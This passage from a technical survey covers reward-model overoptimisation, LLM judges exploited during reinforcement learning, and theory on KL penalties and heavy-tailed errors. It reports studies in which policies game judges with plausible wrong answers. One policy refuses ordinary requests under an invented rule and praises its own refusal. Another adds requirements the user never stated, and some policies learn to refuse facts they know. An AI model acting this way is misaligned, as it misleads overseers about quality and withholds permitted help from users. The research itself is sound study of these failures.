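Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of benchmark would do better. They used mathematics problems, where the correct answer can replace the gold evaluator. For each of 14 publicly available reward models, they ran best-of-n up to 1,024 samples and fitted curves to the proxy score and the true accuracy. Their measure of overoptimisation is

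γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

A γ of zero means that the proxy predicts the true gain exactly. γ also counts gaps that open without any decline in true quality, so it is broader than overoptimisation in the strict sense. It predicted the accuracy of policies trained with PPO fairly well, with r² (the share of variation explained) above 0.7. But computing γ for one reward model took over 500,000 model calls, so they looked for a benchmark that would track it with fewer calls. They tried 16 designs, five of which are in the table.

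| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Number compared | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | GPT-4 before preference training | 1 with 1 | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 before preference training | 1 with 1 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | A randomly chosen model | 1 with 1 | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Randomly chosen models | 1 with 9 | 0.94 |
| Randomly chosen models | Randomly chosen models | 3 with 3 | 0.94 |

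The top row shows the design used in the mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and it predicted almost nothing. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by style without checking any mathematics. Removing such differences, and requiring the correct solution to score higher than several wrong ones, made the test much more predictive. The table covers one of two policy models. The other gave somewhat lower figures (0.84 for the last row) but a similar pattern.

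Static benchmarks can therefore predict overoptimisation, at least in mathematics and over the range that best-of-n explores. But Kim and colleagues found that a benchmark that tracked γ almost perfectly was not the best predictor of PPO results. Its r² with those results was 0.74, while another design exceeded 0.83. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, fit a model that predicts a policy's performance after RLHF from tests of preference and correctness that take fewer resources to run.

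### Errors among the highest scores

Accuracy weights all of a reward model's mistakes equally, but some mistakes affect the optimised policy more than others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the difference for the tilted policy. It assumes that true worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the base policy's answers, and that the proxy rearranges these values among the answers without changing their distribution. The KL divergence is then the same whichever answers the proxy misjudges. An answer that the proxy scores at u receives a weight proportional to exp(u/β), so the average true worth depends mostly on the answers with the highest proxy scores.

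With β = 0.1, a KL divergence of only 1.3 nats, the half of the answers that the proxy ranks lowest make up under 1% of the policy's outputs, so the proxy could order that half at random and do almost no harm. The top 1% of answers already make up 9.5% of outputs. With β = 0.01, at 3.6 nats, they make up 63%, so if those answers are worthless, most of the policy's outputs are too.

Zhang and colleagues mainly consider a proxy that reverses the order of the best answers, and conclude that a reward model must learn to tell excellent answers from great ones. In their model, though, reversing the top 10% never makes the policy worse than it was at the start. As optimisation gets stronger, the policy's average quality approaches the 90th percentile of the base policy's answers. Quality can fall below the starting point only if the proxy gives some bad answers its highest scores. Their formula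 covers this case too, but a reward model that compares excellent answers very well could still overrate a fabrication.

Their experiments used rubrics as the evaluator. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, then refined it by comparing strong answers that the current list scored highest. A smaller model applied the criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained policy's answers against those of a stronger model. Refinement with varied examples raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of strong answers (ties counted as errors) and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker answers. The policy's win rate on medical questions rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. In longer training runs, the policy peaked early and declined rapidly with the original rubrics, while the refined ones postponed the decline until late in training.

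GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so some of the improvement may be a closer fit to what GPT-4.1 rates highly. The gain was smaller, from 0.30 to 0.35, on a separate medical benchmark with criteria from experts. Refinement with less varied examples reached a higher accuracy on strong answers, 49.2%, but produced a slightly weaker policy, so accuracy on strong answers doesn't fully explain the improvement.

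## Language-model judges under reinforcement learning

An LLM judge can check an answer before grading it, which a reward model that only outputs a score can't do. For example, it can work through an arithmetic problem itself or reread the contract clause that an answer explains. Whether it does this matters most when it has no reference answer, one known to be correct, to compare with the policy's. Judges often lack one because developers use them for tasks that have no answer key.

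### Plausible answers and correct answers

A judge without a reference answer receives only the question and the policy's answer. It can test correctness by solving the question itself and comparing the two answers. If it instead assesses plausibility from features that usually accompany a correct answer, such as orderly steps, familiar phrasing and a confident conclusion, it will pass a wrong answer that has them all.

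*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that judges rely heavily on plausibility even when they could judge more accurately. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved 93% of a set of school maths problems. When it judged wrong answers to problems from that set, it accepted 65% of them, despite instructions to solve each problem independently.

The verdicts did carry some information, since the model accepted 96% of correct answers. But how often a judge accepts answers can depend almost entirely on the wording of the prompt. In a test on computer programs, a judge from Meta's Llama family accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones under a strict prompt. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones.

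### What a rising pass rate can hide

The pass rate, the share of answers that a judge accepts, depends on the policy's accuracy and on two properties of the judge. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Together they give

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

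At the start of Zhou's main experiment, the policy's accuracy was 0.209, so the pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716.

During training, the pass rate rose to 0.938 while accuracy fell from 21% to 20%, and the judge accepted far more wrong answers than before. A developer without an answer key sees only the pass rate. If the developer had measured beforehand how often the judge accepted right and wrong answers, and assumed that these rates stayed the same, they would estimate from the new pass rate that accuracy had risen to about 92%.

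Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

A pass rate can't exceed 1, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy. The judge can overstate accuracy by at most 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but by up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. This fits the earlier arithmetic for judges that reply True or False, where exploits were most dangerous on problems the policy could hardly solve.

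Zhou calculates this ceiling from the policy's accuracy before training, because training left accuracy almost unchanged. But accuracy can change substantially during training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a policy that started at 33% accuracy, which would put the ceiling at 0.67. Under one small judge, the policy's accuracy fell to 2% while the judge came to accept practically everything it wrote, so the gap reached about 0.98.

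### Self-play against the model's own verdicts

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. It wrote four answers to each training problem from GSM8K, a standard collection of school maths problems, then accepted or rejected each one. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and used DPO to make the accepted ones more likely. Each of the two rounds used 128 problems, so the policy wrote only about a thousand answers in training. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy on 1,319 test problems, not for judging or training.

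Averaged over three runs, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The policy made about as many errors as before, but they had become more convincing. On a sample of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so the policy hadn't simply learned to write more. These answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

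Zhou also ran the same training but rewarded agreement with the answer key instead. The gap hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO or the data.

In the main experiment, Zhou required answers in an artificial, compact format that suppressed the policy's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The table shows how much this mattered. TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions.

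| Policy and task | Accuracy at the start | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, maths, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When the policy could reason, it had little left to exploit. Zhou argues that harder tasks would recreate the problem without any special format. The best support comes from a programming experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning unrestricted, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate was 0.20. Best-of-16 selection raised the gap to 0.588, while true success rose only from 27% to 29%.

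Exploitation appeared in only some runs when Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In three runs, the pass rate clearly rose without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, it didn't rise, possibly because those runs never sampled the kind of answer that would have started the process, as can happen with any rare exploit.

### Whether other judges catch the errors

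Zhou also had other judges assess the policy's answers from before and after self-play. In the table, "lead" is a judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

| Judge | False-positive rate, before | After | Lead, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
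| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

These figures come from one run, in which the ensemble of three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65%. Zhou calls this a shared blind spot, and the errors did transfer, since every judge accepted more wrong answers after self-play than before.

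The ensemble failed more because each judge was lenient than because their errors overlapped. It already accepted 44% of wrong answers before self-play. After self-play, three independent judges with the same false-positive rates would have accepted about 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The actual rate was only 8 points higher because the judges tended to err on the same answers. An ensemble of judges that each accepted one wrong answer in ten might do much better, even if their errors overlapped somewhat.

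An ensemble loses more of its value when the policy trains against it. In that experiment, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in the training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. The same is then true of any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection, so no such rule will stop a policy that can keep making its errors more plausible. The argument doesn't apply to a judge that rejects some errors however plausible they look, as a judge that checks the answer may do.

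Wang found much weaker transfer between judges. Wang measures exploitation by the fooled fraction,

h = (false-positive rate − starting false-positive rate) / (1 − starting false-positive rate)

which is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 if it accepts them all. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled judges from the Qwen2.5 family during training and gave them to Llama-3.2-3B. For errors that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, h was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with another, so Llama accepted the second policy's errors less often than that policy's ordinary mistakes. For errors that had fooled two larger Qwen judges, h was between 0.07 and 0.36, though some of these "errors" were correct answers that the scoring program had misread. Perhaps a weak judge is so easy to satisfy that the policy never has to write anything that would convince another.

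Zhou contrasts these convincing wrong answers with the exploits in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where a few trivial tokens were enough to get wrong answers past strong judges. The same researchers have since built a reward model to resist such outputs. Developers can screen for a known piece of text, but they can catch a neat solution with a mistake in the last line only by finding the mistake.

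### Making the judge answer first

Zhou instructed the judge to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced after self-play. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Both figures come from 128 test problems. Hiding the policy's answer while the judge solved the problem gave a similar rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

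A judge that really solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy at solving the problems

Strictly, only the judge's accuracy on problems the policy got wrong counts. Zhou puts the limit here at about 0.07. The judge told to recompute exceeded that limit tenfold, so the policy's answer must have influenced any checking the judge did.

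In three runs of self-play that used the independent answer as the training reward, none of about 380 wrong answers was accepted. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward prevented the exploitation without making the policy any better at maths.

Zhou concludes that the improvement depends on the judge committing to an answer first, but some of it may come from extra computation or the stricter exact-match rule. In the repeat with Gemma, for instance, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on. The exact-match rule also removed the judge's discretion over the final verdict.

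The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. In best-of-16 on the programming problems, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227, but raised it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.588 to 0.637. On the maths problems, the method needs answers that a program can compare. When both conditions hold, the judge's own answer can serve as an answer key. An explanation of a contract has no single correct wording, so the judge would have to decide whether its explanation and the policy's agree.

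For open-ended tasks, there is little sign that judges do much better if they write their own answer first. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judges on five collections of answer pairs that people had compared. With a basic prompt, the judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time. Agreement was 73.3% when the judges first wrote a reference answer, and 74.0% when they received one from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model. Explaining how to use the reference made a larger difference. With detailed instructions, agreement was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with GPT-4o's. These tests used fixed answers, so they don't show how any of the methods would perform against a policy in training.

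### Judges that reason before grading

Another way to encourage checking is to let the judge reason at length before it grades. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, many of which have no answer key. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its grades to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges graded immediately, while others reasoned first and were also trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

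Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most reached the top grade from their own judge, while the gold evaluator's grades eventually fell, much as the gold scores did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold evaluator's grades generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Giving the judge a rubric written by the gold evaluator for each request didn't prevent the fall either.

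Policies trained against the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters earned much higher grades from the gold evaluator. Their grades rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs of one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added an assessment that endorsed its own refusal. The gold evaluator gave these outputs high grades even though its prompt already warned against manipulative answers, and several further changes to the prompt didn't help.

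The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, just below the 92.4% of o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025. Another policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. This second policy added requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

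For the technical requests, Arena-Hard tells the judge to write its own answer before assessing the others, but the policy still fooled GPT-4.1. Unlike Zhou's rule, this instruction doesn't make the verdict depend on whether the answers match.

Differences in the judges' accuracy don't explain why the reasoning judges led to higher gold grades. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold evaluator on a scale where 100 is perfect. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, while the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. A larger reasoning judge trained without the gold evaluator's reasoning scored 86.0, yet the gold grades of policies trained against it fell, as they had with non-reasoning judges.

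Imitating the gold evaluator's reasoning was therefore important, perhaps because it gave the smaller judge the same blind spots, so that whatever fooled the judge also fooled the gold evaluator. Policies trained with judges that had learned from shorter reasoning received lower gold grades. Whatever the reason, the experiment is an example of the problem raised earlier, that measured quality can keep rising when the gold evaluator shares the judge's errors.

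The policies based on the other two models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the transfer to GPT-4.1 depended on the base policy. Liu and colleagues had no human grades, so they couldn't measure how far real quality fell.

### Judge quality and the gap between judge and policy

Larger judges resisted exploitation for longer in these experiments. This may be because they make fewer errors for a policy to find, or because their ability exceeds the policy's by a wider margin. The difference matters to developers because policies improve during training and from one generation to the next. A good judge would stay good if only its own quality mattered, but if the margin is what matters, the same judge becomes less safe as the policy gets stronger.

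For the second view, Wang quotes Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who wrote in a paper on training models through debate that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". To compare the two views, Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO, against frozen judges from four model families. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, and Wang converted its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" into the reward.

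AUC measures the judge's quality before training. It is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so a judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The fooled fraction is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Fooled fraction | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.374 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
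| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.673 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.853 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.414 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.654 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
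| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.980 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.802 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.965 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

None of the 12 pairs gained more than 0.04 in accuracy at any point in training, averaged over its runs. This was partly due to the training recipe. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 0.054, but the smaller one gained only 0.022, which could be chance. The smaller policy's lack of improvement therefore can't be attributed to the judges, though the recipe doesn't explain the sharp falls under the weaker judges as easily.

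Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 0.23 to 0.47. Wang examined four of these pairs and found that the policies had mostly become less random. They gave their most probable answer more often, but that answer was hardly more likely to be right than before. A developer who tracked only the training samples could have mistaken the rise for learning.

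The wrong solutions that judges accepted were usually fluent but had a wrong plan or an arithmetic mistake. Even the best judge accepted one in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

In the table, judges with higher AUC tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Across families, size did not reliably predict how often a judge was fooled. With the smaller policy, the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

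To test the rival view, Wang defines the capability gap as

gap = ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)] − ln[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]

where accuracy is the policy's before training. This gap had a weaker correlation with the fooled fraction, −0.30, and its interval ran from −0.80 to 0.34. Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance also count against the gap. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy (2.40) than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy (1.49). If the gap governed exploitation, the first pair should have held out at least as long. Instead, the fooled fraction reached one half about 3.5 times sooner, after 26 steps compared with 90. The other comparison came out the same way.

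Still, 12 pairs can't settle which explanation is right, mainly because gap and AUC are nearly the same measure in this experiment. With two policies, the second term in the formula takes only two values. Among judges paired with the same policy, gap and AUC give exactly the same ranking, so only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the explanations. The difference between the two correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent when many share a judge and every pair uses one of the same two policies.

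AUC also depends on the policy, because Wang calculated it from each policy's own answers. The same judge scored 0.740 with the smaller policy and 0.677 with the larger one. What Wang calls judge quality therefore already includes some of the gap.

The experiment also barely tests the cases that worry Kenton and colleagues, where the judge is less able than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and the two were about equally able, with the judge solving 58.5% of the test problems and the policy 61%. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but the same policy also fooled a judge of its own size almost completely, so the smaller judge could hardly have been fooled more.

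In Zhou's self-play experiments, the same model serves as policy and judge, so both get larger together. After self-play, the original judges accepted 89% of wrong answers at 4 billion parameters, 93% at 8 billion and 89% at 14 billion. Larger judges weren't consistently harder to fool, which is consistent with the gap in ability between policy and judge mattering more than the judge's own ability. But larger models weren't consistently better judges before training either. The 14-billion-parameter model accepted 60% of its own wrong answers, and the 8-billion-parameter model 44%.

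An experiment to decide between the two explanations would need policies of many strengths, including several much stronger than their judges. Meanwhile, developers can keep measuring the judge's AUC on the current policy's answers as the policy changes. This would reveal a decline under either explanation, but it requires a sample of answers whose correctness the developers can establish.

### What the policy inherits from its judge

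The errors described so far were wrong answers that a judge accepted. Developers can reduce these by making the judge stricter, but a stricter judge also rejects more correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that such rejections can do damage well beyond the questions used in training.

Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". Each policy received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a lenient judge, the policies learned to answer nearly every question, so Yue and Vance made the judge stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

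The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that Llama answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. Llama had also known the capitals of 187 former states that did not appear in training, but after training it replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of them. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states, which shows that it still knew most of them.

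To confirm the cause, the researchers set the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand and left all the others unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The policy also refused more than its judge's verdicts called for, including most of the former capitals that the strict judges would have accepted.

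The effect of rewarding wrong answers, however, mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The policy had memorised each rewarded error for its own question. Exploitation did carry over to new problems in Zhou's results, because a convincing way of presenting bad arithmetic works on many questions, while a false fact applies to only one. Yue and Vance found that the effect of rewarding an answer's form also carried over. In all eight runs, policies trained with a grader that favoured long answers gave longer answers to new questions.

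A judge's correct verdicts carried over to new questions little better than its mistakes about single answers did. Policies trained with an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than policies rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own earlier answers. A reward can only make the policy choose differently among answers it already gives, and the policy must answer new questions without the judge.

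Neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate showed that the policies had stopped answering questions about capitals they knew. Policies trained with strict judges refused about as many questions they could have answered as policies trained with equally strict random rejections, but their refusals were concentrated in particular kinds of question. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges were unsure about the same answers. Policies trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they had been able to answer.

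Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers from fairly small models, and used a KL penalty to keep those models close to their starting point. In their one attempt to find a similar effect in a different refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are. Developers can look for them before training by grading answers that the base policy gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question.

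## Limiting how far the policy moves

Yue and Vance used a KL penalty to keep their policies close to the starting point, where an evaluator is most likely to be accurate. The hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues is another reason to restrict the policy. It applies to the set of all policies, but any finite set of policies has at least one non-trivial proxy that is safe. Developers can't use the theorem to find which restriction would make their own evaluator safe, because that depends largely on how common the evaluator's very large errors are and whether they are related to an output's true worth.

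### When more selection still helps

In the simple regressional case that Gao and colleagues analysed, part of every gain in the proxy score is real. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, V has variance 1 and X has variance σ², the expected true worth of an output with proxy score u is

u / (1 + σ²)

With σ² = 3, an output that scores 4 is worth 1 on average, and an output that scores 40 is worth 10.

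In this case, a limit on KL divergence only reduces the benefit. With a limit of K nats, the best policy raises V by √(2K/(1 + σ²)). A limit of ten nats gives a gain of 4.5 with a perfect evaluator and 2.2 with σ² = 3.

The result changes if the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has mean 0 and variance 3 but produces very large values much more often.

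| Proxy score | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

A score of 10 could come from a true value V of 2.5 and an error X of 7.5, or from V = 0 and X = 10. With normal errors, the first combination is about 65 times as likely as the second. With Student's t errors, the second is about 7.5 times as likely as the first, so a very high score is mainly evidence of a very large error.

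A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Student's t and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. A KL penalty would barely penalise such a distribution. The proof takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a chosen constant c. Those outputs score more than t, so the average rises by roughly c or more.

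For example, suppose the base policy's outputs exceed a score of t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. In each row of the table, the average score rises by at least about 10 points.

| Threshold t | Share above t before | Share above t after | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
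| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The policy can raise the average score while moving the least by producing enormous scores very rarely. This doesn't work with an exponential tail, where the same change moves the policy by close to 10 nats however high the threshold is.

Their second theorem shows that in the light-tailed case, limiting KL divergence also limits the average, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The third extends the first to language models. A reward model's score depends only on the finished text, so some policy can produce any chosen reweighting of the texts. Together, the theorems imply that if V is light-tailed but errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in V. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

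These theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With heavy-tailed scores, the formula for the tilted policy has no solution, because the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β. The result therefore depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think that the proxy score and the divergence would probably both keep growing, which could still improve V. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit, where a policy can raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme and there is little pressure to use the allowed divergence to improve quality. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed, but the theorems still matter in practice if the largest scores are extreme enough.

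The fourth theorem is the encouraging one. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. The formula for the tilted policy shows why, since

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

With V and X independent, the policy favours high V exactly as much as it would with a perfect evaluator and the same β. In the normal example, the average of V is 1/β whatever the variance of the error, so halving β doubles the true gain. The error costs extra nats but does no other harm. (To relax the penalty all the way to zero, the tails have to fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.)

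The last two theorems replace the KL penalty with a threshold, so the policy returns only outputs scoring above t. If X and V are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average of V falls back to the base policy's average as t rises, as in the right-hand column of the first table. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit. Replacing the KL penalty with a simple cut-off therefore wouldn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed error.

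### Testing the tails of reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and another with 1.4 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were harder to classify but still consistent with a light tail.

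Sampling says little about the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used Starling's weights to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored about 2.24, only about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's texts. The probability that Llama would write it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

0.01 × (1339.7 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

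and would gain about 0.026 points of reward. The same divergence would be enough to keep only the highest-scoring text out of every 630,000, which would raise the reward far more.

This is good evidence that the search hadn't found a catastrophic exploit. It is weaker evidence that none exists, because the search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The sequence was also extremely improbable. An exploit that the base policy writes once in a billion outputs could make up 1% of the policy's outputs at a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats from the base policy, as in the table above. A light-tailed score also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error, although Kwa and colleagues consider exceptions unlikely.

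### Related errors and bounded scores

If these reward models are typical, the fourth theorem seems to rule out the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality. Outputs with large positive errors may tend to be bad, so selecting for error would also select against quality. Other possibilities are that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

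One of their examples shows that strong selection can fail even when the error depends only slightly on an output's true quality, V. Suppose V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for outputs with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The evaluator is then right on average at every level of quality, and it grades the very best outputs perfectly. But an output with V above 10 occurs about once in 10²³ draws, while a mediocre output with a large enough error to score above 10 occurs about once in two million. Almost all outputs with very high scores are therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues state that the average V of the selected outputs tends to 0 as the score threshold rises, but it actually tends to 1, the top of the mediocre range, because outputs there need slightly smaller errors to pass. With either limit, stronger selection can't produce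 excellent outputs, even though the evaluator would grade them correctly.

Bounding every score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because no output can then score high enough to make up for being extremely rare. Many LLM judges already have bounded scores. Bounding only the reward for the average score isn't enough, because a policy could still reach that bound with a few enormous scores and hardly any KL divergence.

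Bounded scores can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A True-or-False judge can overrate only wrong answers, so its errors depend on an answer's true worth and the fourth theorem doesn't apply. Policies have learned to exploit such judges almost completely.

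A KL penalty therefore guarantees an improvement in V only under assumptions that developers can't easily check and that probably don't hold. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Part of the explanation may be that training stops long before the optimum.

### Stopping early

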